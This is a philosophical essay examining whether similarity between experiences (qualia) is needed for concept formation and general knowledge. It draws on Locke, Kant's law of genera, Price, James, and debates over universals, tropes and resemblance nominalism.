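# Similarity Between Qualia, Concept Formation and General Knowledge

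## The question and its terms

Most words in any language apply to more than one thing. "Horse" applies to every horse, and "red" to ripe tomatoes, fire engines and some sunsets. Philosophers since antiquity have asked how one word can apply to many things, and many have answered that the things resemble one another. A stronger version of this answer places the resemblance in experience, and holds that if no two of a person's experiences were at all alike, that person could form no concepts and would have no general knowledge.

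A father teaches his daughter the word "red" by holding up a ball, a mitten and a ripe tomato, saying the word each time. The next day she sees a fire engine for the first time. Nobody has told her what colour it is, but she points and says "red".

The ball, the mitten, the tomato and the engine are *particulars*, single things as opposed to anything they may share. Events and experiences are particulars too, so her seeing the ball on Monday and her seeing it on Tuesday are two particulars, although the ball is one. "Red" is a *general term*, a word that can be true of many particulars. Along with the word, she has gained a *concept*, which here means a mental capacity to think of many particulars as being of one sort. A parrot could learn the word without gaining that capacity. If she then learns that red tomatoes are sweeter than green ones, she has *general knowledge*, which applies to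 tomatoes she hasn't eaten as well as those she has.

A *universal* is a more contentious kind of entity, one that many particulars can have at once, each having the whole of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if an apple and a ruby are both red because they share a universal, that universal must be in two places at the same time. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. *Nominalism in Metaphysics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of two apples with exactly the same shade of red. Everyone agrees that the apples match in colour, but those who believe in universals say that one colour is present in both, while those who believe in *tropes* say that there are two matching colours. A trope is a particular instance of a quality, such as the redness of one apple. Others hold the stricter view that apples exist but their colours are not additional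 entities. *Nominalism* here means the view that there are no universals, so it includes both the belief in tropes and the stricter view.

### Qualia

The tomato looks a certain way to the child, and that felt quality of her experience is a *quale* (plural *qualia*). *The origins of qualia* (Crane, 2000) traces the word to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who used it in 1866 for what experience is like in a very general sense. It traces the technical use to C. I. Lewis's *Mind and the World Order* (1929). Lewis wanted to separate what experience presents to a mind, which he called "the given", from the mind's interpretation of it. He defined qualia as the recognisable qualitative characters of the given. Each presentation happens only once, but its qualia are "recognisable from one to another experience", so the look the tomato has on Monday may recur on Tuesday.

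Crane observes that this makes Lewis's qualia universals, since the same quale can occur in distinct experiences. A nominalist can instead describe Monday's experience and Tuesday's as two particulars that feel exactly alike. On either description, Lewis's definition requires that qualia be recognisable, so a felt quality that could occur only once, and that its owner could never recognise again, would hardly be a quale in his sense. Anyone who wants to imagine a mind whose qualia are all unlike one another therefore needs a looser sense of the word.

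The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* distinguishes four uses of the term. The broadest covers whatever a person notices when attending to what an experience is like. Philosophers who deny that qualia exist usually have a narrower use in mind, in which qualia are, for instance, nonphysical, impossible to put into words, or impossible for the person who has them to be wrong about. The broad use is enough for asking whether two experiences are alike, and it does not commit anyone to a view about what experiences are made of.

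### Two forms of the problem

Philosophers traditionally call the difficulty about general terms the problem of universals. In *The Problem of Universals and the Limits of Truth-Making*, MacBride denies that there is a single such problem and finds a family of metaphysical, epistemological, logical and semantic problems. Two of these are relevant to the child.

One question, about things, is what makes "red" true of both the ball and the engine. Philosophers call this the One over Many. Devitt (2022), in *Ostrich Nominalism*, quotes the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who asks how "many different particulars can all have what appears to be the same nature". Brower, in *Aquinas on the Problem of Universals*, sets out the options for two white things. They may belong to the class of white things because each has the universal whiteness, or they may simply belong to it, with nothing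 further to explain.

The other question is about minds. How did the child, who had seen three red things, come to apply the word to a fourth? A harder example comes from mathematics. People know that Pythagoras's theorem holds for all possible right triangles, though nobody has seen more than a finite number of them (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008). The distinction between the two questions is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Medieval Problem of Universals*, pagan and Christian thinkers of late antiquity credited Plato with explaining how things come to have their universal features, and Aristotle with explaining how the human mind gets universal concepts from experience.

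An answer to one question need not answer the other. If redness is a universal, wholly present in the ball and in the engine, that alone does not explain how the child acquired the concept, since a child with no colour vision could stand in front of the same engine and not acquire it. If children evolved to say "red" of the right things after three examples, that would explain the child's behaviour but leave Armstrong's question about the ball and the engine unanswered.

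### Plato, Ockham and Locke

In Plato's *Parmenides*, Parmenides raises several difficulties for the young Socrates's theory of ideas, or Forms, which are constant characters, such as the just or the beautiful, under which individual things fall. He then adds that nobody can simply give the ideas up. In Harold Fowler's 1926 translation, whoever denies that the idea of each thing is always the same "will be quite at a loss" and will destroy the power of carrying on discussion. In Tomin's more literal translation (2014), such a person "won't even have whither to turn his mind".

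This is a plausible claim about what thinking requires. If "just" meant something new at each use, no two sentences about justice could agree or conflict. But Parmenides offers no argument in the passage that only a Form could provide this constancy. A stable likeness among just acts might be enough, or a stable habit among speakers of grouping the same acts together.

In the fourteenth century, William of Ockham responded to an argument that universals exist outside the mind. The argument starts from the premise that Socrates and Plato agree more than Socrates and a donkey do. It concludes that the two men must agree in something in which Socrates and the donkey do not, and that since this cannot be another individual, it must be a universal common to both men. In *Summa Logicae*, Book I, Chapter 17, Ockham accepts the premise but rejects the inference. He holds that Socrates and Plato agree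 more by themselves, each being what he is, without any third thing in which they agree.

Ockham thought that likeness is in things and is not a matter of opinion, although he placed generality in minds and words. In a passage Peter King translates in *The Failure of Ockham's Nominalism*, Ockham calls similarity a "real relation". He says that one white thing is similar to another by its nature, and that the intellect no more brings this about than it makes Socrates white. Resemblance nominalists, who hold that things have their properties because they resemble other things, later built a theory on likeness of this sort. Ockham's reply shows that the argument from the donkey is invalid, but not that Socrates and Plato share nothing. King complains that Ockham never explains what makes it true that Socrates is more like Plato than like the donkey, if individuals really have nothing in common.

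In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2* (seventeenth century; Project Gutenberg edition, 2004), Locke also begins from the premise that everything that exists is particular, and asks why most words are nevertheless general. He answers that nobody could remember a separate name for each thing. Some commanders have managed to call every soldier in their army by name, but no one has tried to name every sheep in a flock, let alone every leaf or grain of sand. Even if a speaker could remember all these names, they would be useless in conversation. A man's private name for the crow that flew over him this morning, for example, means nothing to a hearer who never saw it.

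Locke's last reason concerns knowledge, which is "founded in particular things" but grows by "general views". A child with one name for the ball, another for the mitten and a third for the tomato might know a good deal about each, but that knowledge wouldn't help her with the fire engine. (A century later, Kant's law of genera extends this thought from names to nature itself.) Locke allows that names for particulars are useful wherever people often need to single one out, which is why jockeys name their horses.

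Locke's account of how a general word arises also starts with a child. At first she has ideas only of individuals, such as her nurse and her mother. Then she notices that many other things resemble them in shape and other qualities. She forms an idea that leaves out what is peculiar to each and keeps what is common, and she attaches the word "man" to it. Locke concludes that universality "belongs not to things themselves". He doesn't deny that nature makes many things alike, but he says the understanding sorts them, "taking occasion, from the similitude it observes amongst them". In this account, the child has to see the likeness before she has the general idea, so the general idea cannot be what enables her to see it.

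### Where the resemblance lies

Locke moves without comment from saying that nature makes things alike to saying that the understanding observes their likeness. This is unobjectionable for most purposes, but anyone who bases concepts on resemblance has to specify what resembles what, and in the child's case there is more than one possibility. The ball and the engine may themselves be alike, for instance in the light their surfaces reflect. Her experiences of them may feel alike to her, which is *phenomenal similarity*. Or her responses to them may be alike, in that she says "red" to both and picks out either when her father asks for something red.

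These usually go together, but not always. The mitten looks different to the child at noon and at dusk, though the wool has not changed and she calls it red both times. Lewis relied on such cases to distinguish qualia from the properties of objects since, as Crane reports him, one objective colour can give rise to many colour qualia in different situations. A white ball under a red lamp may look to her much as the red ball looked in daylight, and she may well call it red, although the two surfaces are quite different.

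Phenomenal similarity between two experiences also doesn't guarantee that a person will recognize it or respond to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on qualia describes someone looking at a rose of a very specific shade, red-17. While she looks, she knows what it is like to see that shade. Later she sees two samples, red-17 and red-18, and has to choose the one that matches the rose. Sometimes she picks one and sometimes the other, because her memory is too coarse to retain the difference. Her experience of the red-17 sample may be exactly like her experience of the rose, but she still can't reliably match the two.

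Conversely, could responses stay alike while experiences lost all their likeness? Lewis held that if someone could lift a quale out of its network of relations and put another in its place, "no social interest or interest of action would be affected". This does not settle the question, because if a new quale permanently replaced the old one, the child's later experiences of red things would resemble one another just as her earlier ones did. If the quale instead changed at every glance, she would have no recurring look to go by, and whether she could still sort the engine with the ball would depend on whether something other than the look of things could guide her.

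A philosophers' zombie is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person that has no experiences. The child's zombie twin would point at the fire engine and say "red" without any phenomenal similarity. Some physicalists grant that the story contains no obvious contradiction but deny that such a creature is really possible. Even so, if the story makes sense, similarity of response and phenomenal similarity are different notions. It doesn't follow that a creature that has experiences and learns from them could do without any similarity among them.

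The inverted spectrum is a different puzzle that is easy to confuse with this one. Two children might agree in every use of "red" and "green" even though ripe tomatoes looked to one of them the way grass looks to the other. But tomatoes would still look similar in color to fire engines to each child, and the stronger view requires only this phenomenal similarity within a child's own experience.

Saying that "red" applies to whatever the child calls "red" does not remove the need for resemblance, or at least does not yet. Her "red" on Monday and her "red" on Tuesday are two noises, made at different times and perhaps at different pitches. Locke saw that words are as particular in their existence as anything else, so counting the two noises as one word already treats two particulars as being of one sort.

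### Degrees and respects

Two apples of the same shade resemble each other *exactly* in colour. The ball and the tomato probably don't, since the ball is nearer crimson and the tomato nearer orange. Their resemblance is *inexact*, and inexact resemblance comes in degrees.

The two relations behave differently. If A exactly matches B in shade, and B exactly matches C, then A exactly matches C, so exact resemblance divides shades into classes that never overlap. Inexact resemblance doesn't carry along a chain in this way. Lay out a hundred paint samples running from red to yellow, each hardly different from the next. Every neighbouring pair is closely alike, and the two ends are not alike at all, or only barely. Since "red" covers shades that match inexactly, resemblance to the ball cannot by itself settle where the word stops. (In practice her father settles it, by saying "no, that's orange".)

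Exact resemblance alone would help the child little, because she may never see the mitten's precise shade again. If she could apply "red" only where an earlier quale recurred, she very likely could not apply it to the engine. So the recurrence in Lewis's definition is not enough for a concept as broad as "red". Her experiences of different reds, which are different qualia, have to resemble one another.

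The remaining distinction is between *overall* resemblance and resemblance *in a respect*. A ripe tomato resembles a green tomato more overall than it resembles a fire engine. If overall resemblance guided the child, she would call the green tomato red but not the fire engine. She needs resemblance in colour, so the father's choice of examples matters. The ball and the tomato are both round, so from those two she might have concluded that "red" means round, but the mitten rules that out. Ockham made a similar point about concepts in general when he wrote, in King's translation, that the concept of a genus "is never abstracted from one individual"; the mind has to compare several.

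However, comparison does not always pick out the intended respect. Locke describes a child who hears people call a metal "gold", notices only its bright shining yellow, and so calls the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. The likeness is real, but it is the wrong one for that word. King puts a harder case to Ockham. Socrates and a tomcat are both animals and both male, so why should a mind that compares them form the concept of an animal rather than the concept of a male? Their likeness alone does not decide this. If any two things resemble each other in indefinitely many ways, as some philosophers hold, then calling them alike is trivial unless someone says in what respect.

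Given these distinctions, the stronger view requires only that some of a person's experiences be alike, even inexactly, in some respect. The imagined opposite, a mind whose experiences have no phenomenal similarity at all, is therefore extreme. A mind whose experiences differed in colour but were all equally bright could still rely on their similarity in brightness. To have no phenomenal similarity, its experiences would also have to differ in brightness, loudness, warmth, pleasantness and every other respect in which one experience can be like another.

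## The argument that general knowledge needs resemblance

The claim that a mind with no phenomenal similarity would know nothing general rests on an argument with four premises.

1. General knowledge requires concepts that apply to many particulars.
2. A concept applies to many particulars only if they resemble one another.
3. A learner acquires such a concept only by registering that resemblance.
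4. The learner registers it only through similarity between its own qualia.

Conclusion: without similarity between qualia, there is no concept formation and no general knowledge.

The child who learned "red" from a ball, a mitten and a tomato illustrates each premise. She can't know that red tomatoes are sweeter than green ones unless she can think of many tomatoes as red. Her concept is true of both the ball and the fire engine because they are alike in colour. She acquired it by picking up on that likeness, which she couldn't have done if her father had shown her the things in the dark. According to premise 4, she picked up on the likeness because the things looked alike to her.

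Locke holds the first three premises. He says that knowledge grows by general views, that nature makes many things alike, and that a child forms a general idea after noticing the likeness. Premise 4 is much harder to find in any author.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The part about concept formation follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. If a learner can acquire a concept only by registering a resemblance, and can register a resemblance only through similar qualia, then a learner with no similar qualia acquires no concepts. Premise 2 supports premise 3, because a learner can't register a resemblance that doesn't exist.

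The part about general knowledge doesn't follow yet. Premise 1 is about having concepts, but premise 3 is about acquiring them, and a creature might have a concept it never acquired. Suppose infants are born with the concept of a face. The four premises allow an infant to have this concept and know something general about faces even if no two of its qualia are alike.

A defender could close the gap by adding that nobody is born with any concepts, but that is a bold claim. A safer fix would be to extend premise 3 to cover using concepts as well as acquiring them. To apply her inborn concept to more than one face, the infant would then have to register a resemblance among faces.

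Even with this repair, the premises give only necessary conditions for concepts and general knowledge. They don't establish whether a mind with many similar qualia would form any concepts.

### Kant's law of genera

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant discusses what he calls the law of genera, the rule that an inquirer should look for the wider kind to which different things belong. Chemists of his time followed it when they sorted all salts into acids and alkalies, and then began to suspect that even these were two forms of one material. Kant asks what nature must be like for anyone to be able to follow this rule.

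Kant imagines that appearances, meaning things as we experience them, vary so much in content that "even the acutest human understanding" could never find the slightest similarity by comparing them. In that case, he says, the law of genera would not hold, and "we should not even have the concept of a genus", or any other universal concept. Since the understanding works only with such concepts, it would not exist either.

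Kant clearly relies on premise 1 here, and on something close to premise 3. He relies less clearly on premise 2, because he says that nobody could detect a similarity among the appearances, not that they have nothing in common. A similarity that nobody could detect would be as useless to a learner as no similarity at all.

Kant limits the difference between appearances to their content ("I do not say in form"). For him, the forms of what we sense are space and time, so in his imagined world one thing can still be to the left of another, and one sound can still come before another. His claim is therefore stronger than one about a mind whose experiences are alike in no respect, because he holds that universal concepts would disappear even though some likeness remained.

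It is doubtful that Kant is entitled to this. If two appearances could both be triangular, or last equally long, a mind might apparently begin with concepts of shape and duration. A few lines later, Kant restates the claim more cautiously, saying that without homogeneity "no empirical concepts, and therefore no experience" would be possible. Empirical concepts are those that people draw from experience, such as "red" and "gold", so the restatement does not cover concepts of pure shape and duration.

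The restriction to empirical concepts fits the rest of Kant's philosophy. He argues earlier in the *Critique* that people can learn from experience that one event usually follows another, but never that it must, and that the concept of a cause therefore cannot come from experience. So he rejects premise 3, as it stands, for this concept and a few others like it. But he says that if appearances were so confused that no rule connected them, the concept of cause would be "altogether empty, null, and meaningless". This supports the extended premise, since even a concept that nobody had to learn would have no use in a world without the right kind of order.

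Kant calls the case of undetectable similarity "quite conceivable", but holds that homogeneity is "necessarily presupposed" in possible experience. The two statements are compatible because such a world can be described without contradiction, though nobody could have experience of it in Kant's demanding sense of connected knowledge of objects. A mind there might still have sensations. Kant writes elsewhere of appearances that "crowd in upon the soul" without amounting to experience, and he calls such perceptions "less even than a dream".

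He adds that we cannot determine in advance how much homogeneity experience requires. So there is a minimum, but his argument gives no way to tell whether, for instance, a mind whose experiences were alike only in brightness would reach it.

Concept formation requires differences as well as homogeneity. Kant pairs the law of genera with a law of species, by which inquirers should look for differences within every kind, and he says that we have an understanding only if nature contains both. If everything the child saw had been the same red, she would have had no occasion to form the concept.

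### Red, heavy cinnabar

Kant's best-known example of disorder concerns cinnabar, a heavy red ore of mercury. He says that if cinnabar were "sometimes red, sometimes black, sometimes light, sometimes heavy", the thought of red would never bring heavy cinnabar to mind. He also imagines a man who changes from one animal shape into another, and a countryside that on the longest day of the year is sometimes covered with fruit and sometimes with ice and snow.

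This kind of disorder differs from the one in the passage on genera. In a world with erratic cinnabar, red lumps still resemble other red lumps and heavy lumps still resemble other heavy lumps, so a child could learn both "red" and "heavy". But she couldn't learn that red lumps are heavy, because no rule connects the two qualities.

General knowledge requires both likeness and regular connection. To know that fire burns, a person needs fires that are alike and that consistently burn things. Regular connection also depends on likeness, because a rule that red lumps are heavy can hold only where there is more than one red lump. Likeness doesn't depend on regular connection, as the erratic cinnabar shows. The numbered argument covers only the requirement of likeness.

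In his last example, Kant imagines people giving the same name to different objects without any rule. If the father had called whatever he was holding "red", his daughter would have learned nothing from him, no matter how alike the ball and the mitten looked.

### A condition of experience or a guide to inquiry?

Commentators disagree about how seriously to take Kant's claim that experience presupposes homogeneity. Hamid (2023), in *Reason in Kant's Theory of Cognition*, describes the dominant view as methodological, meaning that the law of genera is good advice for scientists, who make progress by looking for wider kinds whether or not nature contains them. Paul Guyer, who thinks that Kant establishes no more than this, objected to a related argument in Kant's later work. He argued that an inquirer needs only to have no reason to believe that nature is chaotic, and he called it "a self-serving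 delusion" to presuppose that nature is orderly because inquiry would benefit from order.

Others read the principle as more than advice. Michelle Grier takes the unity of nature to be an unavoidable illusion of reason that inquiry depends on. Sasha Mudd thinks the demand for unity binds inquirers as a moral principle binds agents. Hamid, building on work by Ido Geiger, argues that we could not have empirical concepts without the principle. On Hamid's reading, Kant holds that a concept consists in the inferences it permits. Anyone who judges that something is gold, for example, may infer that it is a metal and that it dissolves in aqua regia, a mixture of acids. If gold belonged to no wider kind, no such inferences would follow.

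Kant's text supports both sides. He says we must presuppose the unity of nature as objectively valid and necessary, but he ends the discussion by suggesting that his principles might better be called maxims, which express an interest of reason.

The argument about general knowledge doesn't require settling the whole dispute. Guyer objects to the assumption that nature forms a system, but the numbered argument relies only on Kant's claim that if nobody could detect any likeness, nobody would have empirical concepts. A person can accept that claim without believing that nature is systematic.

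Westphal argues in *Kant, Hegel, and the Transcendental Material Conditions of Possible Experience* that without some minimum of regularity in what the senses provide, people could make no judgments and could not even be conscious of themselves. Once that minimum is met, he says, how far they can systematise their experience is a matter for reflection. This is probably the best reading of the passage on genera, since it explains why Kant calls homogeneity necessary but leaves its degree open.

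Westphal then uses this point against Kant, who thought his idealism easily explained why appearances are regular enough. Kant argued that all appearances must belong to a single self-consciousness and so must conform to its rules. Westphal replies that this explains how we know that appearances are regular enough, since otherwise we wouldn't be here to ask, but not what makes them so. On Kant's own account, the material of sensation comes from outside the mind, and the mind cannot make it regular. If Westphal is right, concepts depend on an order in sensation that the mind cannot provide.

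### Price on recurrence

H. H. Price, who taught philosophy at Oxford from the 1930s to the 1950s, reached a similar position without Kant's theoretical framework. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Henry Habberley Price*, he held that people can form concepts only in an environment where things recur, as red things, worms and leaves do. In his view, people could not think if everything they encountered were new.

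Price came to regard "a single characteristic is present in many things" and "many things resemble one another" as two ways of describing the same facts. Broad (1954), reviewing Price's *Thinking and Experience*, explains that talk of universals is handier but can mislead careless people into treating a characteristic as a kind of thing, while talk of resemblance is clumsy but closer to the basic facts. Some philosophers have rejected this neutrality, and Price himself had defended universals against resemblance theories in a 1946 lecture. But his later position shows that premise 2 does not commit anyone to nominalism. A believer in universals can accept that red things resemble one another and add that they do so because they share redness.

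The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Price's claim about recurrence is not obviously true. To rule out learning from a single example, he would need a theory of how people form concepts. The objection is fair, because a boy who has seen one giraffe may well recognise the next, apparently having formed the concept without comparing several.

But the example still depends on resemblance. The boy can recognise the second giraffe only if it is like the first in some way that he can register, which is what the extended version of premise 3 requires. He also looked at the first giraffe for several minutes, so he had many very similar experiences of that one animal.

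In Price's own account, a person registers a likeness through recognition, which he considered the fundamental intellectual process. In the simplest case, someone sees a red thing and recognises the colour. In a more complex case, someone sees a grey lump and recognises it as lead, taking its look as a sign of properties that aren't visible. As Broad explains, even the simple case depends on past encounters, but the person need not remember them or make any explicit comparison. Whichever terminology Price uses, he has to assume an innate tendency to be struck by likenesses that stand out against a background of unlikeness. These likenesses leave a trace in the mind, and a new instance feels familiar when it activates that trace.

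This assumption protects premise 3 from a serious difficulty, because being struck by a likeness is more primitive than judging that it exists. If registering a resemblance meant judging that the ball and the mitten are alike in colour, the child would already need the concept of colour, and nobody could acquire a first concept.

Price also considered a creature that came into existence one second ago with all the apparent memories of a normal adult. Broad imagines it as a cat. The first mouse the cat sees looks familiar to it, and Price counts this as recognition. Broad thinks this claim is little more than a tautology, because Price has made a feeling of familiarity sufficient for recognition.

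Still, the cat is a problem for Price's claim that there could be no concepts without recurrence. He took concepts to be capacities for recognition, and the cat has such a capacity without any history of recurring mice. He thought such a cat logically possible, even if the laws of nature rule it out. So his claim has to be about how creatures come to have concepts, since a creature could have one without recurrence.

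### James on the sense of sameness

William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), requires less of the world than Price does. His chapter on conception begins with the principle that a mind can think of the same thing at different times and know that it is doing so. He calls this sense of sameness "the very keel and backbone of our thinking". But he is describing the structure of the mind, and says it doesn't matter for this purpose whether there is any real sameness in things.

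James first imagines an outer world full of sameness and a mind with no sense of it, and says people would be "none the wiser". He then imagines a mind that has the sense of sameness in a world of unbroken flux, where people would still perceive a repeated experience. He adds that the actual world may be one in which the same thing never comes twice.

The first case supports premise 3, since the likeness of things is useless to a creature that can't register it. The second case counts against the premise. Nobody can register a resemblance that isn't there, but a person can mistakenly take two things to be the same, and James would still say that she was conceiving them as the same. He requires so little that even a polyp would count as thinking in concepts if it once felt that something it had met before was back.

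In James's second case, the child might form the concept "red" through a mistaken sense of sameness, even in a world where no two things were alike. But she could not know that red tomatoes are sweeter than green ones, because there would be no class of red tomatoes for this to be true of. So a follower of James can deny that concept formation requires resemblance among things and still accept that general knowledge about them does.

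### From things to qualia

None of this establishes premise 4, according to which a learner registers resemblance only through similarity between its own qualia. Kant holds that appearances are representations in the mind, and he writes that knowledge would never arise if each representation were "completely foreign to every other". This falls short of premise 4 because he is contrasting foreign representations with ones that a mind has compared and connected, and things can be connected without being alike, such as the sight of lightning and the sound of thunder.

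Moreover, Kant is discussing objects in the passage on genera, where he explains variety of content as variety in "the existing entities". The likenesses that interest him there are often ones nobody can feel. He says psychologists should look for a "hidden identity" between powers of the mind as different as memory and imagination. A chemist can likewise discover that two salts belong to one genus even if they don't look or taste alike.

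A defender of premise 4 might reply that the chemist learns about hidden likenesses from visible signs, such as a colour change in a test, and that these signs must look alike from one test to the next. This is plausible, but it is an additional claim about evidence that Kant doesn't make in the passage.

Price came closer to an argument about qualia. He thought that someone who sees a tomato is directly aware of something red and round, which he called a sense-datum. If sense-data are mental, then recognising red a second time involves two experiences with similar felt qualities. But he declined to say whether sense-data are mental, physical or neither.

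His account of recognition suggests another argument. If recognising something involves a feeling of familiarity that is much the same each time, then any mind that recognises things twice has at least two similar qualia. But the similarity would be between the feelings of familiarity, and the ball and the engine might still look quite different to the child.

James argues against a strong version of premise 4. His example is his armchair, which he saw yesterday and thinks of today as the same chair. Today's thought includes the idea that this is yesterday's chair, and yesterday's thought did not. So he says we cannot know a thing as the same by "two successive copies of the same thought". An exact copy of yesterday's state would leave him unaware that the state had occurred before.

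This refutes the claim that thinking of the same thing twice requires two exactly similar states of mind. But premise 4 requires only some similarity, and two thoughts that differ as wholes may both contain the look of the chair. James raises a harder problem for the premise when he observes that people think of a thing sometimes by a definite image and sometimes by a symbol. Someone who pictures the chair on Monday and thinks only of the word "armchair" on Tuesday has two thoughts with no obvious felt likeness. A defender of the premise would have to say that the word is linked to the image through earlier experiences that were alike, which takes the argument back to how the person learned the word.

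The blog essay *Beyond Identity* comes closest to stating premise 4 outright. It says that concepts depend on similarities "between forms and between qualia", and supports this by describing an "Identity Dust Universe", in which everything is unique. But in that universe things are as unlike one another as experiences are, so premises 1 and 2 already rule out general knowledge there. A test of premise 4 would have to keep the fire engines and tomatoes alike and make only the experiences of them different.

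The other example, pain, is more helpful. Pains are experiences, so if the concept of pain applies to many of them only because they resemble one another, then some qualia must be alike. Premise 2 therefore makes premise 4 unnecessary for concepts of kinds of experience, but for concepts such as "mitten" and "fire engine", someone still has to show that a mind can recognize the likeness of things only through the likeness of its experiences.

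### What "resemble" means in each premise

In premise 2, the resemblance is between the things the concept applies to, such as tomatoes and fire engines. In premise 4 it is between qualia. The change is not a fallacy, because premise 4 is an explicit claim that the two kinds of resemblance are connected. But readers can easily miss how strong that claim is, especially if they assume that experiences copy their objects, in which case similar objects would always produce similar experiences. James found this assumption throughout the older literature on universals, in the maxim that like can be known only by like, and he complained that its writers kept confusing the thing known with the state of mind that knows it. He allowed that sensations, but no other thoughts, might plausibly resemble their objects. Even sensations can be poor guides to how alike their objects are, as with the white ball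 under a red lamp.

"Resemble" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify how things must be alike. If it means being alike in some respect, premise 2 is true but nearly empty, since even a ball and a thunderstorm are alike in having a location. If it means being alike in the respect that the concept picks out, premise 2 is true of every concept, since red things are alike in being red and gifts are alike in being gifts. But then premise 3 explains very little, because a child who could already register that things were alike in being gifts would hardly need to learn the concept. If it means being alike in a way that people notice without being taught, premise 3 is informative but premise 2 is false, because a scarf, a bicycle and a kitten may all be gifts, yet they are no more alike in this way than things people buy for themselves.

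The best remedy is to restrict premises 2 and 3 to the first concepts a learner acquires. The American philosopher W. V. Quine thought that children rely on an innate sense of similarity to learn their early general terms, and "red" is a good candidate. "Gift" would come later, with the help of simpler concepts of people, objects and giving. The conclusion still follows if nobody can acquire later concepts without having earlier ones. An opponent would then need to find a concept that does not depend, even indirectly, on any likeness that the learner simply notices.

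"Register" must also keep the same meaning throughout the argument. A machine with a light sensor can sort red tomatoes from green ones, and in a thin sense it registers their likeness. If premise 3 requires only this, premise 4 is false, since the machine presumably has no qualia. If registering a likeness means feeling it, premise 4 is close to true by definition, but premise 3 becomes much harder to defend, because it would require showing that nobody could acquire a concept by responding to likenesses they never felt.

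## Whether resemblance requires universals

According to premise 2 of the argument about general knowledge, a concept applies to many particulars only if they resemble one another. Some philosophers think that things can resemble one another only by sharing universals. If they are right, a nominalist who accepts the premise must conclude that nothing resembles anything else and that no concept applies to more than one thing. If things can resemble one another without sharing a universal, nominalists and realists can both accept the premise.

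### Two apples of the same shade

We naturally say that two apples of exactly the same shade of red are the same colour. In *Universals*, Armstrong (1989) explains why he no longer thinks this gives some support to the conclusion that one colour is present in both. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler had distinguished strict identity from identity in "a loose and popular sense". Armstrong illustrates the loose sense with two visitors to a zoo, who can properly say that they see the same elephant even if one sees its front and the other its back. The apples may likewise be "the same colour" only in the sense that both belong to some larger group, such as a group of things that resemble one another.

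Armstrong still thinks that the apples share a universal. He doesn't think every general word stands for one, and he leaves it to science to discover which universals there are. One of his main reasons for believing in them is that they explain how resemblance behaves. If one apple resembles another, the second resembles the first to the same degree. And if one thing exactly resembles a second, which exactly resembles a third, then the first exactly resembles the third. This often doesn't hold for inexact resemblance. A woman may resemble her sister in looks, and the sister may resemble their mother in character, while the woman is not much like her mother.

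If resemblance consists in sharing properties, the logic of identity explains why it is symmetric, and why exact resemblance is transitive but partial resemblance is not. Any property A shares with B is one B shares with A. If A and C each share all their properties with B, they share them all with each other. If each shares only some properties with B, those may be different properties, so A and C need not resemble each other. Anyone who treats resemblance as basic has to accept these facts without an explanation.

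Armstrong ranks trope theory, which gives each apple its own redness, a close second to his own view. Exact resemblance sorts tropes into classes that never overlap, so a class of exactly similar rednesses can replace the universal in almost every case. Tropes also make it easy to compare colours. Red is more like orange than like yellow. A red apple may be more like a yellow apple overall than like an orange traffic cone, but its redness is always more like the cone's orange than like the other apple's yellow.

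If the two rednesses are distinct tropes, then apparently each apple could have had the other's redness, yet this swap would seem to change nothing. Some trope theorists reply that a trope could not have belonged to any other thing. Armstrong regards the swap as a minor oddity, but he thinks this reply has its own drawback, since it adds an unexplained necessity to the world.

Rodriguez-Pereyra (2013), in *Resemblance Nominalism, Conjunctions and Truthmakers*, explains the features of things without universals or tropes. He holds that whole particulars, such as apples and people, are the only things involved, and that they have their features because they resemble one another. On this view, an apple is red because it resembles all the red things. In his example, if Socrates, Plato and Aristotle were the only white things, the fact that Socrates resembles Plato and resembles Aristotle would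 make it true that Socrates is white.

Most people would say instead that the apples resemble each other because both are red. Rodriguez-Pereyra developed the resemblance view in his 2002 book *Resemblance Nominalism*. According to MacBride's review of the book, he admits that the view conflicts with the ordinary intuition that a thing's properties don't depend on how other things are. He thinks the theory's benefits outweigh this drawback.

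In *On What There Is*, Quine (1948) declines to explain why red things are alike. His invented opponent, McX, argues that red houses, red roses and red sunsets must have something in common, namely redness. Quine replies that the word "red" is true of each of them, but that "redness" names no further entity. He says that their all being red "may be taken as ultimate and irreducible", and that McX explains nothing more by bringing in redness.

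Armstrong had earlier called this position ostrich nominalism, because he thought Quine was ignoring the One over Many, a question Armstrong believed every philosopher must answer. The complaint isn't quite fair, since Quine does answer it by saying that nothing explains it. Quine is also right that "the apple is red because it has redness" explains nothing if we can say no more about redness. But Armstrong's universals have other uses, such as explaining why exact resemblance is transitive, and Quine's position gives up these explanations along with the empty ones.

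### Blue and green

Anyone who does without universals needs cases in which things are alike but have nothing identical in common. The most famous case comes from a note in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739, Hume Texts Online edition). Blue and green are more alike than blue and scarlet. If this were because blue and green shared a part, blue would consist of that part and another in which it differs from green. But Hume thinks the idea of blue has no parts. He concludes that colours, sounds, tastes and smells can resemble one another "without having any common circumstance the same".

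He supports this with a second argument. All simple ideas are alike in being simple. Their simplicity can't be one of several parts, because an idea with several parts would not be simple. So they are alike in at least one way that doesn't consist in sharing a part.

Hume also explains how people can talk about respects of resemblance without supposing that a thing has separate elements. Someone who sees a globe of white marble can't separate its colour from its shape, even in thought. If she then sees a globe of black marble and a cube of white marble, she notices two different resemblances, one between the white globe and the black globe and the other between the white globe and the cube. To consider the shape of the white globe, she thinks of the whole globe while attending to its resemblance to the black globe.

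Edmund Husserl rejected this approach in his *Logical Investigations* (1900–1901). He argued that when two things are alike, they are alike in some respect, and that respect must be strictly the same in both. The two apples are alike in colour, so there must be one colour that both have. If the colour of one apple were merely like the colour of the other, we could ask in what respect the two colours were alike, and then ask the same about that respect, without end.

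Husserl's principle is plausible for the matching apples but much less so for blue and green. Blue and green presumably share the identical feature of being colours. But scarlet is a colour too, so this cannot explain why blue is closer to green than to scarlet. Husserl needs another feature that is identical in blue and green and missing from scarlet, and Hume argues that nobody can find one.

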